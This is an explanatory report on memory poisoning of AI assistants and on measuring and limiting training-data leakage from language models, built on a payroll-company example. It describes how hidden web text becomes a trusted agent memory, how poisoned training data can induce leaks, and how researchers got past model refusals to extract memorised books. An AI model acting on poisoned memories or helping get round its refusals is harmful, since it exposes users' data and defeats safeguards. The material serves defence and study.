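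There are further reasons not to rely on checks made when a memory is saved. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that these checks perform much worse when attackers go beyond planting a plainly false entry, for instance by splitting the harm across several entries that each look innocent. Even without an attacker, models are poor at judging whether a conversation supports a memory. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), one model approved 85% of 78 unsupported memories when it saw only the passages they cited, and 77% when it had the full history and a more detailed check.

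### Source labels, instructions and expiry

If every memory entry is labeled with its source, the assistant can give less weight to a web page than to its user. But the label has to stay with the information when the assistant rewrites it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent recalls what looks like its own note and sends the data to the attacker.

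*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which memory entries from low-trust sources could change an agent's beliefs only to a limited extent. An attacker who passed poisoned content through a trusted tool succeeded every time, because the entry took on the tool's high trust. The attack never succeeded when the entry's trust was based on the content's original, untrusted source. The study only simulated this tracking, and a real system that follows content through every tool and summary is hard to build. *MemLineage* (2026) is one design for such a system. It gives each entry a digital signature and keeps a graph of which entries the model derived from which others.

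The limit also blocks correct updates from low-trust sources. In the same synthetic test, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average when the correct update came from such a source. A customer's email saying that her company has changed banks is one such update, so the assistant needs a way to get the change confirmed instead of ignoring it.

A common recommendation is to have the assistant treat memories only as information and take standing instructions from a list that the company or the user controls. Torres and colleagues include such a rule in their defence but didn't measure its effect alone. Their attacks suggest that it would help in some cases. Politely worded poison rarely got an assistant to exceed its permissions, such as by sending email without review, but it was still effective at leaking information. A memory such as "Mallory handles compliance now" contains no instruction,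 but an assistant that believes it may copy Mallory on every contract.

Expiry is also mostly a recommendation. Microsoft advises users to clear their assistant's memory periodically if they have clicked on questionable links. Sunil and colleagues tried a system in which trust in an entry declines with age, alongside other checks, and found the cut-off hard to set because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks. Without a time limit, poisoned memories don't necessarily lose their influence. In Yang and colleagues' longest runs, their influence declined in four memory systems, but in the fifth, Letta, which always keeps a core of memories in the model's context, they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. An expiry date should also pass to anything the model derives from the entry, because otherwise the assistant can renew a false memory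 indefinitely by rewriting it.

### Checking a memory before acting on it

AM-Sentry's second stage examines each entry when the assistant recalls it. A language model drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions but don't come from a trusted source, make claims nobody can verify, or contradict trusted information. With both stages in their strictest form, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on the small Llama model. The defense made answers slightly less accurate. In one memory design, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models.

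A different kind of check compares the recalled entries with one another and flags any that doesn't fit with the rest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that one such defence, A-MemGuard, works when the attacker has planted only a few entries but fails when the planted entries form the majority.

For decisions with serious consequences, the payroll company can avoid relying on the assistant's memory. Before changing a bank account or recommending a supplier, the assistant could look up the current entry in the customer database or the approved supplier list. None of these experiments tested such a lookup, but its protection depends on who can edit those records, not on whether a model can recognise a lie.

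### A supplier preference, from web page to removal

Suppose an office manager asks the payroll company's assistant to summarise a web article about firms that print payslips. Hidden text in the article says that her company prefers one of these firms. The assistant has a standing instruction to remember useful preferences, so it stores "We prefer this firm for payslip printing". TechRadar reports that Forcepoint has warned of much the same attack, in which hidden text on a page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later.

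AM-Sentry's middle version might well have let this entry through. A preference has a type score of 0.5, and a web page of unknown origin would probably have *o* = 0, so the entry would score 0.5 on the second test and pass, just below the limit of 0.6. If the judge considered the entry essential for future tasks, it would also pass the first test, even with a reliability score of zero. A confirmation request that named the web page would have had a better chance of stopping it, because the manager knows she never expressed a preference.

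Three weeks later, she asks for a shortlist of printing firms. The assistant recalls the entry, puts the firm first and notes in its stored summary of the session that the team is leaning towards it. It also saves a procedure for requesting quotes, with the firm's name in the first step. The memory now holds three poisoned entries, two of which the assistant wrote while working for the company.

A colleague notices that the firm isn't on the approved supplier list and asks why the assistant recommended it. If the entry has a source label, the colleague can find out within a minute that the preference came from a web page and that no employee confirmed it. Without a label, the entry looks like something the manager once said, and she may even believe she said it.

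The company should quarantine a suspect memory entry before deleting it, so that the assistant can't use it but investigators can. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends this order, along with recording what the assistant derived from the entry, because deleting it first could destroy the evidence needed to find the rest.

Finding derived entries is the hardest part. In Yang and colleagues' tests with ordinary poison, 18% to 40% of the sessions that recalled any poison recalled at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the original attack. With poison tuned to each memory system, the share was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original would have left poison in all of those sessions. Secrets are similarly hard to delete. *MemCut* (2026) removed the message in which a user had disclosed a fact, along with entries derived from it. A model given the related material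 still in the store could recover 85% to 99% of the facts. An assistant using its normal search recovered far fewer, so a company that tested the deletion only by asking the assistant would have overestimated how well it worked.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a way to find everything derived from a poisoned entry at once. Whenever the model writes an entry, the software links it to every memory and message the model could see at the time. Deleting the web-page preference then also deletes the summary and the procedure. This removes some harmless entries that the model wrote with the preference in view, so the software writes new summaries of the affected sessions from whatever remains. Adding the tracking to Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, took about 140 lines of code and revealed that Mem0's delete function copies the deleted text into a second database.

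If the company has no such records, it can search for the firm's name and read everything the assistant stored after the date of the article. It can also restore a copy of the memory from before that date, but it would lose three weeks of legitimate entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists other places where a deleted memory can remain, including raw logs, embeddings, cached prompts and memories shared with other agents. The shortlist may also be in the document index by now. After cleaning these up, the company should start a new session, ask for payslip printers again and check both the answer and the entries the assistant recalled to produce it.

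## Measuring how much training data a model gives away

The payroll company can open its assistant's memory and delete an entry, but it can't tell which tickets the model's weights contain by reading them. It has to test the trained model to find out what a customer could learn about someone else's ticket. Researchers use three kinds of test.

| Test | Question | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
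| Extraction | Can someone recover the text of a record? | Gives the model the start of a record and checks whether it writes the rest | Share of records recovered, or number of attempts needed |
| Membership inference | Did the developer train on this record? | Compares the model's behaviour on the record with what one would expect if it had never seen it | Recall at a given false positive rate |
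| Planted canaries | How strongly has the model memorised a known secret? | Adds invented secrets before training and ranks them afterwards | Exposure, in bits |

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a unique, invented record that a developer adds to the training data in order to look for it later. Carlini and colleagues described the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The payroll company could write a fake ticket in which a fictitious customer gives a random six-digit account code. After training, it would put each of the million possible codes into the ticket in turn, calculate the model's perplexity for each version, and sort the codes from lowest perplexity to highest. The real code's position in the list is its rank, and

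exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank).

If the real code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, the maximum for six digits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the codes in the model's order.

If the model has learned nothing about the code, the code's rank is random, and the chance of an exposure of at least *b* bits is about 1 in 2ᵇ. An exposure of at least ten bits from a single canary would therefore be strong evidence of memorisation, since it would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tries. But a company that planted 1,000 canaries should expect about one such result by luck.

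The company also controls how often each canary appears. It could plant 20 codes once, another 20 four times and another 20 sixteen times, and see how exposure rises with repetition. The codes planted four times would give it an idea of the risk to a real customer who quoted her bank details in four separate tickets. The results apply only to secrets that resemble the canaries, though, because a model may memorise names or complaints more or less easily than random digits.

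A high exposure doesn't mean the model will readily write the code. The real code can rank first among a million even if the model would produce it only once in 10,000 attempts. The company needs an extraction test to find out how often the code would appear.

### Extraction with more than one attempt

In the usual extraction test, testers give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it writes the next 50 exactly. They normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The output is the same every time, so testers need only one query per passage.

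*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how a test that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can miss a leak. In one passage that Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model had memorised, the correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 steps. At the next step it was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token and never returned to the passage. The test therefore recorded the passage as safe. Many deployed assistants choose partly at random among the likelier tokens. With that kind of sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

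If one sample reproduces a record with probability *q*, then *n* independent samples reproduce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For *q* = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time. To reach a chosen probability *p*, the attacker needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

attempts, which comes to 2,302 for a 90% chance. One success can be enough, because an attacker can often check a phone number or card number elsewhere.

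The tester can calculate *q* from a single pass over the record instead of running thousands of samples. The model assigns a probability to each correct token in turn, and *q* is the product of those probabilities. Hayes and colleagues compared this shortcut with 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. The payroll company can use the shortcut because it has the model's weights.

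Small probabilities also add up over many records. Suppose each of the company's 5,000 tickets had a *q* of 0.001. An attacker who knew how every ticket began and prompted the model once with each beginning would recover about five tickets, even if greedy decoding recovered none.

The difference was large in tests on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's mail that was part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under repeated sampling.

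Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from an attacker who gets only a few attempts. If a passage counts as extracted only when the attacker has at least an even chance of getting it, an attacker needed about 17 attempts per passage on the 2.8-billion-parameter model to match the extraction rate measured with greedy decoding.

With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck without having memorised it. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from a different collection that they treated as unseen. When the test required a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails met the threshold, compared with 4.4% of the training emails, so luck explains little of the result.

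The tester still has to decide what value of *q* is acceptable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum probability and counts a passage as extracted if *q* reaches it. Hayes and colleagues recommend no value, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked stock phrase. The payroll company could set a much lower limit for salaries and bank details than for greetings. It should also consider how much of a ticket's opening an outsider could guess. Someone who knows a client's name and the layout of the support form already knows much of it.

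### What researchers have extracted from released models

An attacker who doesn't know how any record begins can still collect whatever the model produces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried this on nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with short fragments of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised text, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token memorised strings. The total depended heavily on how much text the team generated. One model produced about 590,000 of these strings in the first billion tokens and more than 30 million in 500 billion.

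The same method recovered almost no training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The team suspected that the model's training as a chat assistant was hiding what it had memorised. They found a prompt that made it abandon its chat style and produce training text 150 times as often. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text. The prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presented two attacks that undo this kind of chat training and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other proprietary models.

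In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book.

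To measure the result, their software finds passages that match the book word for word and joins neighbouring matches separated by only a few words. It then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is

(matched words, in the right order) / (words in the whole book).

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Attempts needed to bypass the first refusal | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
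|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the opening until the team had tried many altered versions of the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Gemini still had safeguards, since at first it stopped returning text after a number of requests, and the team had to change its settings and the wording of the request to continue.

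GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% partly reflects refusals and isn't a good estimate of how much the model had memorised. Even 4.0% of this novel is about 3,200 words.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Among the exceptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books with over 94% recall, two of them still under copyright in the United States. All four models failed to continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, which suggests that the other passages came from memorised training text. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each model and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most.

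These figures can't be applied directly to support tickets, because most tickets appear once in a training set, while a famous novel can appear many times. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often the training data repeated them. But the experiments do show that a refusal can hide memorised text without removing it. The payroll company should therefore calculate *q* from the weights as well as asking the assistant for other people's tickets, since a differently worded request may get past its refusals.

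The companies have since replaced all four models and gpt-3.5-turbo with newer ones. In December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems, but they didn't test the newer models, so their figures are weak evidence about the models now in use.

### The dispute over membership inference

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on a record and treats a low loss as a sign that the model trained on it. But a model also has a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard out-of-office reply.

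Studies usually report results as AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and other studies found that early attacks on language models often did little better than guessing in fair tests.

Other studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but many of them used flawed test sets. They took text from before the model's training cutoff as the training records and newer text as the outside records. Newer text mentions later events, so an attack could separate the two groups by date without detecting membership. The payroll company can avoid this mistake by setting aside a random sample of tickets before training and using it as the outside records.

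It remained unclear whether the attacks were weak or the task was nearly impossible. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used LiRA, an attack that requires many reference models, some trained with the record in question and some without it. For a record *x*, it calculates

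(likelihood of the target's loss on *x* if it trained on *x*) / (likelihood of that loss if it didn't).

In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training set. LiRA compares results for the same record from models trained with it and without it, so it doesn't flag an out-of-office reply just because the reply is easy to predict.

The team trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When they trained each model once on the recommended amount of data for its size, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Strong attacks therefore work, but only moderately well under ordinary pretraining conditions. The largest model was still far smaller than a commercial one.

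Training on the same data more than once made membership easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This matters to the payroll company because developers often make several passes over a small fine-tuning set. But the experiments trained models from scratch, so the figures may not apply to fine-tuning.

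The company could run the strong attack on its own model. Training 128 reference models is too expensive for a large pretrained model, but if fine-tuning on 5,000 tickets took half an hour, 128 runs would take 64 hours. Fewer might be enough, since Hayes and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first few dozen reference models.

### Performance at a low false positive rate

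An average such as AUC can hide the most damaging cases. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate tickets and wants to know which 100 of them the company trained on. An attack that flags 60% of the training tickets and 30% of the others has an AUC of about 0.65. But it flags 60 training tickets and 2,970 others, so only 2% of its flags are right and the attacker learns almost nothing about any particular customer.

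Now suppose that a different attack identifies 5% of the training tickets, wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, and can only guess about the rest. It flags five training tickets and about one other, so an attacker who acts on a flag will be right about five times out of six, and the privacy loss for those five customers is nearly complete. But the attack's AUC is only about 0.53, which makes it look harmless.

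A tester should therefore fix a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the share of training records that the attack finds at that rate. Measuring such a low rate requires a large comparison set of records held out of training. With 1,000 held-out tickets, a 0.1% rate means one wrong flag, so a single unusual ticket could change the result.

The two measures can also move in different directions. In the experiment with the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass over the data raised the AUC substantially but didn't improve the attack at very low false positive rates, and at some of those rates it made the attack worse.

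An attacker can correctly and confidently guess that a record was in the training data and still be unable to extract it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. They then calculated how hard each one would be to extract. For the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. The company needs to test for both membership inference and extraction, because a low extraction rate doesn't protect a client that wants to hide the fact that it is a client.

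### Using membership signals to extract text

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, combined the two kinds of attack in a method they call membership decoding. At each step, the attacker takes the 20 tokens that the target model considers most probable and compares their probabilities with those from a smaller reference model. If *f* is the target's probability for a token and *r* is the reference model's, the score with their usual setting is

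2*f* / (1.5*r* + 0.5).

Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the word from the training record 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses the common word. But if the reference model gives the same two words 0.5 and 0.05, their scores are 0.80 and 1.39, and membership decoding chooses the word from the record. The target gives that word a much higher probability than the reference model does, which suggests that the target was trained on the word in this context.

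Chen and Shokri tested the method on Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, using the last ten tokens of training passages from seven sources. They grouped the passages by how many of the ten tokens the target model failed to rank first, given the correct preceding text. With one such token, membership decoding recovered 5% to 9% of passages on average, depending on the model. With two, it recovered less than 1%. Greedy decoding recovers none of these passages by definition.

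The method also fails on some passages that greedy decoding gets right. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding recovered 10.5% of all passages, and membership decoding recovered about 87% of those. Including the passages that only membership decoding recovered, its total was roughly 9.9%, slightly less than greedy decoding alone. An attacker who ran both and could recognise the right answer would reach about 11.3%. These totals are approximate because they combine averages over the seven sources, but the method seems to add only a little to the overall risk.

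Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of passages as partially memorised. That label seems too broad, since a model can predict several of ten tokens correctly in text it has never seen. Their experiments also don't settle the dispute over membership inference, because the attacker already knows that the start of each passage was in the training data and only has to find the next word.

Membership decoding requires token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces provide. The payroll company's customers see only the assistant's text, so they couldn't carry out the attack through the chat window.

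### Poisoning that makes other people's records leak

All these tests measure a model as it is, but an attacker who can add training data may be able to make it leak more. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Truth Serum* (2022). In one of their attacks on image classifiers, the attacker adds copies of a target image with the wrong label. The model's output on that image then depends heavily on whether the correctly labelled original was also in the training set, which makes membership much easier to infer. The attacker needs a copy of the target image but doesn't have to alter the original in the training set.

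Later work extended the idea to language models. Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned records greatly increased leakage from one model but had little effect on another. Zhang's and Wen's teams demonstrated attacks in which a supplier prepares a model to leak before the customer has collected any data.

A leak test on last year's model therefore doesn't cover this year's, even if the company has changed only the tickets. It makes sense to plant new canaries in every round of training and put some in the customer's half of the ticket, since Furukawa and Oprea's attacker wanted the customer's words. The company should then ask the finished assistant for examples of customers' questions on each common topic and search the answers for the canaries. This test will probably miss a leak that depends on a secret trigger.

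## Limiting what a model memorises and repeats

The payroll company can keep sensitive details out of its training data, change how it trains the model, or control what the finished assistant outputs. The data is a sensible place to start, because a model can't memorise a bank account number it was never trained on.

### Omissions, duplicates and masks

The assistant needs examples of how staff explain a late payment, but not anyone's real salary. The company could leave out whole ticket categories, such as changes of bank details, and delete the form fields for pay and account numbers. These steps wouldn't remove personal data that customers typed into the message itself, or personal data in the web text on which the developer pretrained the model.

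Details repeated in the training data are the next priority. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on about 83,000 examples. These included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether its reply contained that address or number.

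When the training data contained ten copies of each value, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 88.1% of the values and LLaMA-3.2-1B 64.4%, but Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none. With 50 copies, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 61.7%. Gemma-2-2B was also trained on the same 50 values at different frequencies, to rule out that some values were simply easier to learn. It reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

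Deleting duplicate records would have prevented most of this leakage, because every copy in the experiment was identical. In real tickets, a customer with a phone number in her email signature may repeat it in 20 different tickets, and a duplicate filter won't match any of them. The company should therefore search for repeated values as well as repeated tickets. Some memorisation will still remain. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) cites earlier studies in which deduplication only partly reduced it.

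Masking replaces an identifier with a label such as "phone number". OpenAI (2026) describes its Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that does this for eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It can run on a laptop, and users can adjust it to favour recall or precision. OpenAI warns that it may miss uncommon names, initials and identifiers specific to one field, and that it doesn't guarantee anonymity.

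Salaries aren't among the eight categories, so the payroll company would have to fine-tune the filter or add its own rule. It should also measure the filter's recall on its own tickets. If the tickets contained 10,000 identifiers, a filter with 98% recall would miss 200. Even with every identifier masked, a person can still be recognisable, for example as the only finance director at a bakery in a small town.

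### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. The usual way to achieve it for a language model is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training:

1. **Choose a batch.** The software picks training examples at random.
2. **Compute a gradient for each example.** Ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient, but here the software needs each example's gradient *gᵢ* separately.
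3. **Clip.** It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length *C*, so that no example can pull the weights harder than that.
4. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size *B*.
5. **Track the privacy loss.** Each update reveals a little more about the data, so the software keeps a running total and stops at a chosen limit.

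The update in the fourth step is

(1/*B*) [Σ *gᵢ* · min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖) + noise],

where the noise has a standard deviation of *σC* in every coordinate and *σ* is a number the developer sets. Clipping is necessary because noise can reliably hide an example's influence only if that influence has a known maximum. A large batch helps because the software divides the same amount of noise by a larger number. This puts a small company at a disadvantage, since it can't put more than 5,000 tickets in a batch if it has only 5,000.

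Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), state how strong the protection is. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ.

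With a small ε, the company would have been nearly as likely to get the same model without a given ticket in its training data. δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each ticket in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ should be far smaller than one in 5,000. The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't go back to the private data.

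### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Membership inference has a simple limit under this definition. *That which we call private* (2019) gives it as

recall ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.74% of the training records, because *e*² is about 7.39. The attacker may still be fairly sure about those records. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can become at most 1/(1 + *e*^−ε) certain, which is 88% for ε = 2.

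At ε = 8, that ceiling rises to 99.97%, and the limit on recall exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker at all. These limits describe the worst case, in which the attacker knows nearly everything except whether the record was in the training data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) notes that the limits are tight but that training with ε = 8 can still provide some protection.

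For extraction, the protection depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret anyway. Che and colleagues prove a limit that, when δ is zero and the chance of guessing is small, comes to

chance of success ≤ *e*^ε × chance without the model.

An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of finding it without the model and at most a 0.074% chance with it. For a four-digit code, the limit with the model is 7.4%. If the secret is which of ten pay grades someone is in, a single guess succeeds 10% of the time without the model, and the guarantee allows up to 74% with it.

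### Whose data the guarantee covers

Each of these limits protects one unit of data, which may be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything from one person. If the unit is a ticket and a customer has written *k* of them, the ε for that customer is *k* times the ε for a single ticket.

| Tickets from one customer | Her ε, at 2 per ticket | Highest possible recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
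|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit |

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes two ways to protect a person's data as a whole. The payroll company can keep only one ticket from each customer, or it can keep several and adjust the privacy calculation. But a secret that several people know can still leak. If three employees of the same client have each quoted the client's bank details, protecting each employee separately isn't enough, and the company should protect all of the client's tickets as a single unit.

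The same multiplication is why the guarantee is no defence against coordinated poisoning. It tightly limits the effect of a single poisoned document. If clean data would produce a certain backdoor one time in a million, adding one document can raise that to at most about seven in a million at ε = 2, plus δ. But if an attacker plants 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor in pretraining, the ε for the whole set is 500. The multiplier *e*^500 has more than 200 digits, so the upper bound is far above 1 and no longer limits the backdoor's probability.

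δ grows with the group too. Under the usual conversion at ε = 2, a δ of one in ten billion exceeds 1 for a group of just 13 records. To give a group of 250 an ε of 2, the company would need an ε of 0.008 per document, which would require so much noise that the model would learn very little. Clipping and noise might still weaken a real attack, but the mathematics doesn't promise it. From the training procedure's point of view, 250 documents that agree with one another are a pattern worth learning, just like 250 honest tickets about a new tax form.

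### VaultGemma

The largest published test of private pretraining is VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences.

The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Seven copies of a one-sequence document would have a combined ε of 14. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. They add that protection per user would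 be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

The team ran the usual 50-token extraction test for memorisation on about a million passages from the training data, but counted copies with up to 10% of the text changed as well as exact ones. They found none, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages. The test wouldn't detect a model that reproduced a phone number correctly but got the surrounding sentence wrong.

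This protection made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares its scores with those of GPT-2, released in 2019, and a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

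Sinha and McKenna put the gap at roughly five years of progress, though VaultGemma scores below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. No larger model of this kind seems to have appeared since. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still used VaultGemma to show that the method works at production scale, and Noor and colleagues chose VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model that November.

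### Private fine-tuning

The payroll company is more likely to use differential privacy for fine-tuning. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes open-source software for clipping, adding noise, batch selection, privacy accounting and auditing. Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and recovered none of the 800 values from any of the four models, in three training runs each. Sampling ten replies per value didn't recover any either.

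That result is better than the guarantee, which covered only single examples. For a phone number with 50 copies, the formal ε was 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The noise evidently prevented these models from learning the values, but a stronger attack might recover some.

The effect on ordinary ability varied widely between models. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

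Clipping without noise barely affected accuracy, but it did not reliably prevent extraction and has no mathematical guarantee. At ten copies, it cut LLaMA-3.2-1B's extraction rate from 64.4% to almost nothing. At 50 copies, though, that model reproduced every value, and Gemma-3-1B reproduced more with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

Private pretraining doesn't protect data that a company adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the privately pretrained VaultGemma reproduced 45.8% of the values that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect data that the downloaded model had already memorised.

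Models also state more falsehoods after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that it hadn't seen in pretraining. The model then wrote articles on the same topics, and software checked each claim against the originals. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so the model had learned little or nothing about these topics from private training.

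In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. The same effect protected the phone numbers, because DP-SGD affects useful facts and secrets alike if they are equally rare. The payroll company could use private fine-tuning to teach the assistant how to phrase its replies, and keep facts such as the refund limit in the document index.

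### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. A company might want this when a customer asks it to delete her tickets. Common methods train the model to be less likely to produce the original text, or to reply that it doesn't know.

Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal representations before and after unlearning. They hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. The study concludes that the model still encodes the sensitive knowledge and that unlearning mainly changed how the model puts it into words.

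Further training can restore knowledge that a model was made to forget. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama-2 models treated with three common unlearning methods rapidly recovered the forgotten material when researchers trained them on it again. Models treated with a newer method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained from scratch without the material. A model can relearn anything it is trained on again, so only the speed of recovery is informative in this test.

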